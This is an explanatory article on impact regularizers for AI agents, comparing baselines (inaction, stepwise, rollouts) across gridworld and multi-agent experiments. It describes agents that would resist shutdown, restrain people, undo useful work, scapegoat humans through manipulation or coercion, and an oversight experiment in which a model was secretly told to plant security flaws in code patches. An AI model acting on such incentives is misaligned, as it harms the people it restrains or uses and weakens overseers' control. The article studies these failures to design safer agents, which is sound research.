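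The incentive is worst where doing nothing leads to disaster. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that inaction is not a safe comparison for an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the agent does nothing, the car probably crashes. An absolute penalty measured against that outcome would reduce the agent's reward at every step for keeping the car intact. Arbital's encyclopedia-style page *Low impact* gives the hypothetical example of an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the world's death rate where it was.

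Some undoing is good. For example, people would want an agent that opens a door on its way out to close it again. A designer who wants to prevent offsetting therefore has to separate changes that were the point of the task from those that were only a means to it.

### Rewarding the agent for keeping the task done

Krakovna and colleagues propose making this distinction in the task reward. In the Vase gridworld, the agent gets its reward when it takes the vase off the belt, regardless of what happens to the vase afterwards. They suggest instead giving it a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is off the belt, and 0 otherwise.

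With an absolute deviation of 0.6, the agent then gains 1 − 0.6β for each step in which the vase is safe, which is positive for any β below about 1.67. At β = 1, the agent gains 0.4 per step by leaving the vase alone and loses that gain if it puts the vase back. With the one-time reward of 50 points, no positive β gave this result.

The proposal assumes that the task reward describes what the agent should do and the penalty covers what it should not do. Krakovna and colleagues argue that it is fair to ask a designer to specify which effects are part of the task, even though nobody can list every possible side effect. They did not test the proposal in their experiments.

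Lindner and colleagues note that designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt, although they care about the consequences, such as the vase not being broken. They argue that for all but simple tasks, nobody can assign a reward to every consequence. Any consequence left out has a reward of zero, so the agent has a reason to undo it if it differs from the default.

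Daniel Filan raised this difficulty on AXRP. If an AI invented something as useful as the internet, the benefit would come from everything people did with it, which no reward function could list. The agent might satisfy its reward with an invention that exists but that nobody can use. Krakovna agreed that it is hard to specify all of a task's later good effects, and thought that doing so might require information about human preferences. Side-effect penalties were supposed to reduce the need for such information.

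Lindner and colleagues give three further objections. First, many tasks have no distinct completed state, because the agent earns reward bit by bit as it works. Second, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh the penalty for new side effects. At β = 1, the agent in the example has 0.4 points per step to spare, so it would accept further damage with a deviation of up to 0.4 if that were the only way to keep the vase safe. Third, an agent with a one-time reward has nothing to lose from being shut down once it has finished, but an agent that earns 0.4 per step indefinitely would lose 40 points (at γ = 0.99). Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is "still an unsolved problem" and that it calls for a new baseline.

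The repair stops the agent from destroying the rescued vase by rewarding it for keeping the vase intact, but that reward also depends on what other people do to the vase. If the owner later decided to smash it, the agent would lose the same 40 points, so it would have a reason to stop the owner, much like the agent that took away the sushi. The formal definition of interference would not cover this, because it sets the task reward to zero.

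## Can a better comparison remove both incentives?

The agent in the Vase gridworld puts the rescued vase back on the belt because it would otherwise lose reward for the rescue at every remaining step. With the stepwise inaction baseline, it loses that reward only once. This baseline compares the current world with one in which the agent skipped only its last action, so earlier actions are the same in both and add no further penalty. Putting the vase back would not recover the lost reward, because it is a new action with its own penalty.

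Other people's actions also happen in both worlds, as they do with the inaction baseline, so the agent incurs no penalty when the human in the sushi restaurant eats the dish. In theory, this one change removes both the incentive to stop people and the incentive to undo useful work.

### Effects that arrive late

The simplest form of the stepwise baseline can fail to penalize delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase will break two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is whole and the agent could still grab it, so all ten states in the running example remain reachable and the deviation is zero. By the time the vase breaks, the agent's last action was something else, and skipping that action would not have saved the vase. The vase is therefore broken in the comparison world too, and the deviation is again zero.

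Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by using *inaction rollouts*. After each action, a model of the world predicts two futures in which the agent does nothing from then on. One future starts from the current state and the other from the baseline state. If the agent has just put the vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first future and stays whole in the other. For each state x, the *rollout value* is a weighted average of how reachable x is over the whole predicted future:

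RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · (R(s₀; x) + γ · R(s₁; x) + γ² · R(s₂; x) + …)

Here s₀ is s, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent does nothing. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The deviation measure compares these averages instead of the plain reachabilities. If the vase breaks after two steps, six of the ten states are out of reach from then on, and the deviation is 0.6γ², or about 0.59 at γ = 0.99.

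Turner's original method compared the two futures at a single later step, which is simpler to compute but misses anything that happens after that step. The weighted average covers every later step but gives distant ones little weight. The deviation would be about 0.22 if the vase took 100 steps to break, and about 0.004 if it took 500. An agent with this penalty could therefore still start very slow damage with almost no penalty.

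Rollouts change which plan scores higher in the Vase gridworld. Suppose β = 10, the measure is absolute, and the vase would break two steps after the agent left it on the belt. The agent receives a single penalty of 5.9 points for rescuing the vase and keeps 44.1 of its 50. If it then puts the vase back, it loses another 5.9 points and ends with 38.2. With the inaction baseline, the same two plans earned −52 and 38. Not putting the vase back is now the better plan at any positive β, and the rescue is worth making up to a β of about 85.

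Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues in 2019 support this. Agents left the rescued vase alone under all eight versions of the penalty with the stepwise baseline and rollouts, but reliably did so under only two with the inaction baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline also passed the Sushi and Box tests. The only other combination to pass all three tests was undiscounted, truncated relative reachability with the inaction baseline. That combination doesn't penalize reversible mess, so a designer who also wants to discourage such mess would have to choose the stepwise baseline.

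Krakovna and colleagues have no equivalent results for the off-switch gridworld, because they computed their rollouts with a shortcut that works only in deterministic environments, and that gridworld includes randomness.

### The open door

Rollouts miss another kind of delayed effect, one that the agent has to set in motion to do its task. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent has to go to the store. It must open the door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent should go out and close the door behind it.

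Suppose again that β is 10 and that six of ten states require an intact vase. When the agent opens the door, the rollout shows the vase broken one step later, so the agent loses about 5.9 points, whatever it does next. Once the agent is outside, its next action is compared with skipping that action, which would let the wind break the vase. Walking away therefore adds no further penalty. Closing the door takes an extra step and, under an absolute measure, loses another six points, because the vase is now whole in one world and broken in the other. Since closing the door doesn't recover the first penalty either, the agent has no reason to save the vase.

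The inaction baseline handles this case well. It compares the actual world with one where nobody ever opened the door and the vase is whole, so the agent would lose six points at every step after the vase broke. The agent closes the door to avoid that penalty.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives a version with higher stakes. An agent has to drive along a straight road, and once it has accelerated, the car keeps moving unless the agent does something. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The rollout at the start of the trip already includes the collision, so the agent is penalized for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. At the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent loses nothing by driving on and would probably lose something by stopping.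 In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong said he thought this showed that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. The agent treats the collision as a harm before it sets off and as normal afterwards.

Closing the door and braking at the light are good offsetting because they undo something that was only a means to the task, whereas putting the vase back on the belt undoes the task itself. Neither baseline distinguishes these cases, since the stepwise baseline always removes the incentive to offset and the inaction baseline always keeps it. According to Krakovna's post, a baseline that doesn't hold the agent responsible for past effects also removes its incentive to clean up after itself.

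Krakovna prefers to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent for every step in which the vase is safe, which has the drawbacks that Lindner and colleagues listed. Where such a reward is not feasible, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a task reward. In the Vase gridworld, the agent receives the reward when it takes the vase off the belt. From then on, the baseline is a world where the agent leaves the safe vase alone, so putting it back would count as damage. In the door example, the agent receives no reward until it reaches the store, so the baseline is still a world where the door stayed closed, and the agent shuts the door.

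| Comparison | Reason to stop other people's changes | Reason to undo the task's own result | Reason to close the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inaction from the start | No | Yes, with most deviation measures | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | No | No | No |
| Inaction, restarted at each reward | No | No | Yes |

The baseline in the last row seems to remove both incentives in theory, but Krakovna reported no experiment with it. It also depends on rewards being rare and marking real achievements, whereas many designers add small rewards for progress to make learning easier. If an agent earned one at every step, the baseline would restart at every step and become the stepwise baseline again. Restarting also means that an agent that broke something on the way to a reward would stop losing points for it once the reward arrived. Krakovna therefore adds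 a rollout at each restart so that the agent is at least penalized for damage still to come.

The stepwise baseline also has a practical advantage. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the reward depends on the current state and action. The stepwise baseline requires only the previous state, while the inaction baseline also requires the number of steps since the start. Krakovna suggests picking one state at random from the do-nothing future and comparing everything with that.

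Adam Shimi, another commenter, proposed comparing both options at the red light with the present moment, since killing somebody is a bigger change than braking. Turner replied that he liked this idea and kept returning to it, but that it would give the agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now, so being switched off would count as a very large change.

### Credit only for what is possible by default

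The future-task reward with a reference agent, which stopped the interference in the Sushi gridworld, takes a different route. If the real agent needs N steps to finish a future task and the reference agent needs M, the task is worth

γ^max(N, M) = min(γᴺ, γᴹ)

Krakovna and colleagues proved that in a world without chance, no policy earns more of this reward than doing nothing, which is their formal condition for having no interference incentive. Whatever the agent does, max(N, M) is at least M, so the task is worth at most γᴹ, which is what an agent that does nothing gets. This limit holds for every task at every step, so doing nothing also earns the highest total reward, however likely each future task is and however far ahead the agent looks. Without the reference agent, whether the agent gained by blocking depended on both the likelihood of future tasks and how far ahead it looked.

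The experiments used five gridworlds. The one called Vase here is separate from the conveyor belt gridworld and has a vase on the shortest path to the goal. Two new gridworlds, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, have boxes in the way of coins, and the agent can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes against walls, where they get stuck. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

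| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, neural network, no reference agent | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
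| Future tasks, neural network, with reference agent | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the gridworld with three coins. In the four gridworlds that test for side effects, the reference agent made no difference to the results, so preventing interference did not worsen them.

This is better evidence than the 2019 tests provided, in two ways. Krakovna and colleagues set β to the highest value at which the agent still completed its task, instead of tuning it with the hidden performance score. A designer could choose β the same way outside a simulation. Also, instead of relying on a perfect simulator, the agent learned from its own experience what happens when it does nothing, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never tried this. An exact model gave similar results.

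The neural version still interfered about once in 20 episodes. The theorem assumes exact values, and if a network overestimates a few of them, blocking can look worthwhile. The network, which had only one hidden layer of 30 units, also caused side effects that the exact version avoided.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem shows that the auxiliary reward gives the agent no reason to interfere, but not that the agent has much reason to hold back. In the two-state world, with equally likely tasks and β = 1, an agent with a reference agent earns 0.045 more by letting the change happen than by blocking it when γ = 0.9, but only about 0.0005 more when γ = 0.999. If the sushi dish were on the shortest route to the goal, a far-sighted agent would take the dish to save a single step.

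Offsetting also remains. In a world without chance, the value of a future task can be split into two parts:

min(γᴺ, γᴹ) = γᴹ − max(γᴹ − γᴺ, 0)

Averaged over equally likely tasks, the second part is the truncated form of relative reachability. The real agent cannot influence the first part, which depends only on the reference agent. The incentives are therefore the same as those of discounted, truncated relative reachability with the inaction baseline, and that penalty made the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the task reward to prevent it, but none of their five gridworlds tests for it.

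Combining the future-task reward with the stepwise baseline does not fix this, and the same equation shows why. The stepwise comparison starts from the agent's own previous state, so the agent can now influence the first part, and it earns more when the comparison world has more options. Suppose the agent takes the sushi off the belt. At the next step the dish is intact in both worlds, all ten states are reachable, and the average value is 1. If the human eats the dish, it is gone from both worlds and the average value is 0.4. The agent therefore gains 0.6 at every step by taking the food away, just as with the starting-state baseline. The stepwise baseline prevents interference when the designer penalizes lost options, but the incentive returns when the designer instead rewards the options that remain.

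### Random events

The proof also fails when chance plays a part. Suppose the person who walks into the room knocks over the vase 10 percent of the time. Krakovna and colleagues simulate the real agent and the reference agent separately, so the person may knock over the vase in one simulation and not in the other. Suppose also that a future task needs the vase, and ignore discounting. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both simulations with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the agent keeps the person out of the room, the vase is safe in the agent's own simulation and survives in the reference simulation with probability 0.9, so the agent gains 0.09 by stopping someone who would probably have done no harm.

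The gain disappears if both worlds share the same random seed. The person then knocks over the vase in both worlds or in neither, and the task is worth 0.9 whether or not the agent steps in. Outside a simulation, an agent that has kept a visitor out cannot find out what the visitor would have done. Krakovna and colleagues list interference in worlds that involve chance among the problems for later work.

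### What counts as doing nothing

All of these remedies need a default, and the stepwise baseline has the same problem in a moving car as the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where skipping any action means letting go of the wheel. Compared with the resulting crash, nothing the agent does inside the car counts as damage, so it loses no reward for spilling coffee on the seats. Following the road would be a better default, but a designer would have to define such a default separately for each kind of task. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner suggested training a deliberately less capable policy and using it as the default, so that the agent's actions are compared with what would normally happen.

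Krakovna insists that the default should describe what happens without the agent, not what ought to happen, so if somebody dies while the agent does nothing, the death is not the agent's effect. The 2020 paper takes the default as given and leaves others to choose it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define the default without choosing an action for the agent. Their model includes a separate rule for how the world changes if nobody deploys the agent, and under that rule people keep improving their surroundings. In their example gridworld, the default future is worth 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state people had already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would still make. An agent that kept the world as it found it would therefore destroy almost half of the value. Marklund and colleagues use the default to judge an agent's performance,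 not to calculate a penalty. A designer who wanted to use it as a baseline would need a good prediction of what people would do without the agent.

### Tests in larger worlds

Relative reachability and attainable utility were both first tested in worlds with a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, introduced a much harder test and noted that neither method was ready for large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. An agent moves around the grid and earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. No cell can appear or die right next to the agent, so the agent can disturb a pattern just by walking up to it.

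A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli made attainable utility work there in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They kept the comparison with the noop at each step but replaced the many random goals with a single one. To get it, they let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. They measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the world had evolved by itself.

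| Task | Side effects compared with an agent without a penalty |
|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% |
| Build patterns, with random spawning of yellow cells | 39% |
| Remove patterns | about 75% |

In the task with random spawning, the agent also earned 11 percent more reward than the agent without a penalty. With more green cells, it earned less. A high enough penalty weight made the agent stop moving.

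Turner and colleagues also tried penalizing the agent for the number of cells that differed from the starting state. This caused few side effects in the three tasks where nothing changed unless the agent acted. In the task with random spawning, the agent usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. That fits the idea that a starting-state baseline breaks down once the world changes on its own. However, Turner and colleagues did not examine whether the agent was trying to hold back the yellow cells.

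They did not test for interference separately. Their score compares the result with natural evolution, so it would have counted freezing a changing green pattern as a side effect, but in most of the tasks the green patterns were not changing. They also write that they neither assume nor model another agent. *SafeLife 1.0* had mentioned future games with several players, which would be the natural setting for such a test.

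William Overman and Mohsen Bayati applied the same kind of penalty to language models in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. A strong model scores several possible actions for usefulness, and a panel of weaker models, the overseers, also scores them. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious default action. This is a stepwise comparison that uses the overseers' scores instead of the agent's ability to reach other goals.

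The weight on the penalty, λ, changes after every action:

λ_new = λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 if it wasn't, α is the violation rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, each violation raises λ by 0.285 and each clean action lowers it by 0.015. So 19 clean actions offset one violation, which keeps the long-run violation rate at about one in 20.

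Overman and Bayati tried this on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the patches, and half the time it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in its most thorough patch. Without the penalty, 55 percent of the chosen patches carried a flaw and 29 percent solved the problem. With a target of 5 percent, 5.0 percent carried a flaw, but only 14.3 percent solved the problem. Always choosing the cautious default would have solved 12 percent.

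They also compared their method with a fixed weight in a gridworld where wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter. At nearly the same violation rate, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjusted weight and 62 with the fixed one, because the adjusted weight let it take more risks in winter.

The guarantee assumes that the default action never causes a violation, and this assumption fails on the winding road. The guarantee also covers only the long-run rate of violations. Overman and Bayati warn that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because the algorithm can learn only from violations that have occurred.

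Their violations are things the agent itself does wrong, and in the software and wildlife experiments, nobody else makes a harmless change that the agent could block. The closest thing to a test of interference is a set of text adventure games, where one of five overseers scores how far each action respects other characters' autonomy. In one game, with a target of 10 percent, the violation rate fell from 21.5 to 10.9 percent. That rate combines 13 categories, including deception, theft and physical harm, so it does not show whether the agent became less likely to stop other characters from doing what they chose.

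## Should an agent answer for what people do in response to it?

The human in the sushi restaurant eats the dish whatever the agent does, so both inaction baselines leave that choice out of the penalty. Real people also react to what an agent does. Someone who would never have touched a vase may break it because an agent has moved it. The vase is then broken in the actual world but intact in the world where the agent did nothing, so the agent loses reward for something a person chose to do.

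In 2018, Turner traced clinginess to agents treating people as objects in the world. His example is a small forest fire in California. An agent might light the fire, persuade somebody to light it, incite somebody without meaning to, start a chain of events that convinces somebody to light it, or set it off through a butterfly effect. People see very different degrees of responsibility in these cases, but in each one the fire happens if the agent acts and doesn't happen if it does nothing. An agent that could foresee everything would count all five fires as its own effects, and would have a reason to restrain anyone whose reactions might add to its penalty.

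### Three versions of the comparison

Turner's remedy was to model people as players in a game, with choices of their own, and work out which effects the agent is responsible for. Turner assumed that the agent can identify every relevant person and perfectly predict what each would do. Let effects(H, M) be the set of side effects, immediate and delayed, that occur if the human follows policy H and the agent follows policy M.

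In the simplest setting, each of them chooses once, so neither has time to react. The agent answers for whatever would not have happened if it had done nothing:

effects(H, M) − effects(H, nothing)

Next, suppose they choose repeatedly, but their options and the consequences never change. Each faces a row of buttons with bad effects, and the human responds to the agent's first press by pressing a button too. The formula above counts the human's button against the agent, because the human would not have pressed it if the agent had done nothing. Turner therefore changes the comparison world. The agent still does nothing there, but the human acts as if they had watched the agent carry out its plan:

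effects(H, M) − effects(H after seeing M, nothing)

The human now presses the button in both worlds, so its effects drop out.

In the realistic setting, one choice changes which later choices are possible. Suppose the agent pushes a vase to the left, the only place the human can break it, and the human breaks it. In the comparison world, the human tries to break the vase on the left, but it isn't there. Nothing breaks, so the agent again answers for the human's decision.

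To fix this, Turner goes through the plan one action at a time. For each step t, the agent simulates one future in which it stops after action t and another in which it stops after action t − 1. Effects that appear only in the first future belong to action t. By the time the human breaks the vase, the push has happened in both futures, so the breakage drops out. (This works only if the simulation for the push itself leaves out the human's later decision. Otherwise the vase breaks only in the future that contains the push, and the agent answers for it after all.)

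In this *iterative counterfactual*, Turner counts only effects that also occur at the same moment under the full plan. Without this condition, an agent that knocks a vase off a table and catches it would be counted as breaking it, because a simulation that stops after the first action shows a broken vase. The agent runs two simulations per step, so computation grows with the length of the plan and doesn't depend on how many people are involved.

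### Answering for people or working through them

The iterative counterfactual removes clinginess, but Turner noticed that it creates another problem. If the agent is never penalized for what humans do, it can avoid the penalty for an effect by manipulating, threatening or forcing a human into causing it. Turner calls this *scapegoating*.

Penalizing the agent for people's reactions therefore gives it an incentive to limit their freedom, while exempting those reactions gives it an incentive to use people. Turner did not regard this trade-off as a flaw in the formula. The designer's options range from holding the agent responsible for everything that follows from its actions to assuming that nobody can corrupt the humans. An agent with good goals would apparently still behave well under the iterative counterfactual. But an agent with bad goals, which is the main case a side-effect penalty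 is meant for, would be about as dangerous as before.

### Would the agent really restrain people?

Krakovna doubted the first half of the trade-off. She replied that putting people in stasis is itself a large effect, so an agent that answers for their reactions might instead avoid influencing them unduly, which would be good.

An example shows how far each argument goes. Suppose a vase stands in the agent's way, and a person nearby will leave it alone unless the agent moves it. If the agent moves it, the person will fetch a hammer and break it. As before, β is 10 and a broken vase gives a deviation of 0.6. The deviation measure is absolute and undiscounted, each extra step costs one point, and each penalty counts once, to keep the sums small. With the inaction baseline, the agent has these options:

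| Plan | Cost of extra steps | Penalty | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the vase and leave the person free | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Move the vase and lock the person out for the day | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Go around the vase | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Move the vase and hide the hammer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty for the lock assumes that the person would otherwise have spent the day cooking, eating and throwing things out, and that stopping all this produces a deviation of 0.8.

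Krakovna's argument holds for the lock. Locking the person out incurs a larger penalty than letting the vase break at any β, because both penalties grow together. Going around is better than either, so the agent has some reason not to provoke people. But hiding the hammer is better still. The person would not have used the hammer that day if the agent had done nothing, so hiding it blocks only the reaction and brings the world closer to the baseline. Restraining people has a large effect only when it also stops things they would have done anyway. Under a truncated measure, even stopping those things adds no penalty, because uneaten food only adds to what the agent can reach. Locking the person out then incurs a penalty of one point, the same as hiding the hammer.

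Turner replied to Krakovna that he did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset.

An agent also can't avoid people's reactions when those reactions are the point of the task. One reader of Turner's analysis imagined an AI that finds a cure for cancer and keeps it secret, because publishing it would cure many people as a side effect. Turner agreed that this could happen, but thought less benign failures were more likely. People can also react to an AI that does nothing. They will probably conclude that the design doesn't work and try another, so the inaction baseline includes whatever the replacement does.

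Krakovna suggested that the real trade-off might be between offsetting and manipulation. The inaction baseline penalizes effects that the agent brings about through people, but it can lead the agent to offset, or undo, its own work. Turner's step-by-step comparison avoids offsetting but doesn't penalize those effects. Krakovna wondered whether some combination of the two could avoid both problems.

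The stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts comes close to such a combination. When the agent moves the vase, the rollout predicts that the person will break it, and the agent loses six points. Talking the person into breaking the vase would carry the same penalty as breaking it directly. Once the agent has moved the vase, the person's reaction is part of both the actual world and the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by hiding the hammer.

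In a later exchange, Krakovna called it desirable that an agent with this penalty prefers actions that people react to less. Turner objected that the agent would also have a reason to restrain people in advance, as hard as it could. The example supports Turner's objection. The agent can hide the hammer before touching the vase, while the person doesn't intend to use the hammer and hiding it carries no penalty. When the agent then moves the vase, nothing breaks in the rollout. The agent loses one point in total, as it did with the inaction baseline.

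| Comparison | Penalty for effects brought about through people | Reason to block people's reactions | Reason to undo the task's own result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes, with most deviation measures |
| Turner's iterative counterfactual | No | No | No |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Yes | Yes, but only in advance | No |

### Splitting the penalty

Turner guessed that a better formula, if there is one, would either restrict what the agent knows at each step or use something like the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who contributed to it. Each person's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Breaking the vase required both the push and the hammer, so whoever joins second adds the whole six points. Each is second in half of the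 orders, so each gets three.

In the example, this halves both bad incentives but doesn't remove them. Hiding the hammer adds one point to the agent's penalty and avoids three. If the agent wants the vase gone, getting a person to break it carries a penalty of three points instead of six. The shares stay the same even if the agent forces the person to swing the hammer, because the vase would survive if either of them were absent.

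Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, divide a side-effect penalty among robots that are harmless alone but harmful together. For example, several warehouse robots carrying large shelves can block a corridor that human workers need. A central program calculates the joint penalty R. For each robot it also finds R_min, the lowest the penalty could have been if that robot alone had changed something under its control, such as the size of its shelf. The robots then share the penalty in proportion to

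½ · (R* + R − R_min)

where R* is the largest penalty possible. Suppose R* is 10 and R is 6, and that one robot could have brought the penalty down to 2 while the other could not have lowered it at all. Their weights are 7 and 5, so they lose 3.5 and 2.5 points. The robot that could have done more pays more, but the one that could have done nothing still pays.

The method worked well in a small physical test. Two wheeled robots, on a map where they could not avoid every side effect, encountered harmful states 40 percent of the time when they ignored side effects and 10 percent of the time with the divided penalty. Rustagi and Saisubramanian passed over the Shapley value because it takes too long to compute for hundreds of agents. (*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) does use it in training, but to divide credit among the actions of a single agent.)

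All the contributors in these tests are cooperating robots, which replan once they receive their share of the penalty. A person with a hammer receives no such signal, so assigning half of the penalty to the person would reduce the agent's share without giving anyone else a reason to be careful.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) is about measuring how much of an action's effect passes through other people. It considers an AI that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override the AI. Suppose the AI suggests treatment C and the patient does badly, and a simulation shows that the patient would probably have done better if the AI had suggested E. That could be because E is the better treatment, or because E is such a poor suggestion that the clinician would have overridden it.

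To tell these apart, Triantafyllou and colleagues construct a world in which the AI acts as it really did, but the clinician does what they would have done if the AI had suggested E. Any change in the outcome then comes through the clinician. This is close to Turner's second comparison, where the human reacts to something the agent never did. In their simulations, much of an action's effect often came through other agents. They also show that one generally cannot determine the size of this effect from data without further assumptions about the role of chance, which makes Turner's assumption of perfect prediction seem demanding.

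*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses the Shapley value to divide the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents among those agents. The result describes how an outcome came about, but a designer would still have to decide how much of the clinician's share the AI should answer for.

### Influence and coercion

Turner asked whether any method free of value judgments could distinguish an agent that forces a human at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something after which the human decides to break it. After working on the question only briefly, he became somewhat more pessimistic. He suspected that a solution would require difficult judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Side-effect penalties were meant to avoid such judgments.

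In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (September 2018), Turner wrote that the dilemma had seemed to be strong evidence against any simple concept of impact. He then decided that it was a mistake to think in terms of effects on the world, and proposed attainable utility, which does not depend on identifying who caused a change. But people's reactions to an action still affect how much it changes the agent's abilities, so the agent can still have a reason to restrain people in advance.

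Human judgments of blame depend on more than who did what. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked people about cases in which a human and an AI together hack bank accounts. When one told the other to hack the accounts, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the instruction or followed it. When the instruction was only to make money and the other chose to hack, participants blamed whichever one did the hacking. So it matters how freely the agent acts, as in Turner's gunpoint case, but also whether the agent is human. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg model how people judge whether somebody helped or hindered another, and find that these judgments depend on both the person's intention and the difference the action made. A penalty that only compares two worlds does not take intention into account.

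Developers already draw such lines by judgment. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance written for Anthropic's model Claude, under which directly causing harm is worse than helping a person who then causes it. In the guidance's example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, though being a distant cause of harm isn't good either.

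Another approach is to remove the agent's reason to use people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns one point and the short way earns ten, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. Farquhar and colleagues calculate the reward as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

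In the vase example, this would mean calculating both the reward and the penalty as if the person did what they would have done anyway. The agent would then gain nothing by hiding the hammer or by persuading the person to use it, which removes both halves of Turner's trade-off. But it would also have no reason to care that moving the vase leads the person to break it, and an AI with a cure for cancer would get no credit for the patients who took it.

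Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that side effects on people can remain. In a simulated recommendation system, their method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. The drift continued because users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some. The designer also has to choose which parts of the world the agent may not use as a means to its goal. This experiment ruled out using users' preferences this way but let the system try to win their loyalty, on the grounds that there is nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

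## Does protecting people's options, rather than the agent's, solve the problem?

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent could still do. An agent that takes the sushi off the belt keeps all ten states reachable for itself, but not for the human. If an agent holds the only key to a room, the room counts as reachable even though nobody else can get in. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can stay accessible entirely through the efforts of others. A reachability measure can then stay the same while a person's own actions matter less and less.

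One response is to measure what people can do rather than what the agent can do. Proposals for doing this differ mainly in how much the agent has to know about what people want.

### Counting the next person's prospects

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for the prospects it leaves to whoever comes next, as in a kitchen that students share. While the agent works, it receives only its task reward. When it finishes in state s′, it also receives

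γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a guess at the reward another person can expect to collect from a given state, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The *caring coefficient* α₂ sets how much the agent values other people's rewards. The designer can discourage harm without rewarding help by replacing V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with a version of Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward that has no reference agent. In that version, the agent considers only what it could do later itself. The table shows how many extra steps the next person needed in four simulated kitchens.

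| Kitchen | Agent ignores the future | Agent considers its own abilities | Agent considers the next person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Can't cook | 0 | 0 |
| Peanut | Can't cook | Can't cook | 0 |
| Salt | Can't cook | 1 | 0 |
| Cookies | 0 | −2 | −2 |

In the peanut kitchen, the next cook has an allergy the agent doesn't have. An agent that plans as if it will be the next cook takes one step to clean up, which isn't enough for the allergic cook. An agent that plans for that cook takes two steps to disinfect the kitchen. In the salt kitchen, a tall agent puts the shaker on the top shelf, where a shorter person takes longer to reach it. The agents in these tests already knew who would come next and what that person would want to do.

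In these kitchens, nobody else acts until the agent has finished, so we can't tell from them whether it would interfere with people while it works. In an earlier version of the paper, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) had two agents work at the same time and share one key. The caring agent received its own reward plus α₂ times the other agent's. Returning the key lowered its own reward by one point and raised the other agent's by 90, so it returned the key whenever α₂ was above 1/90. When α₂ was above 1, it let the other agent use the key first.

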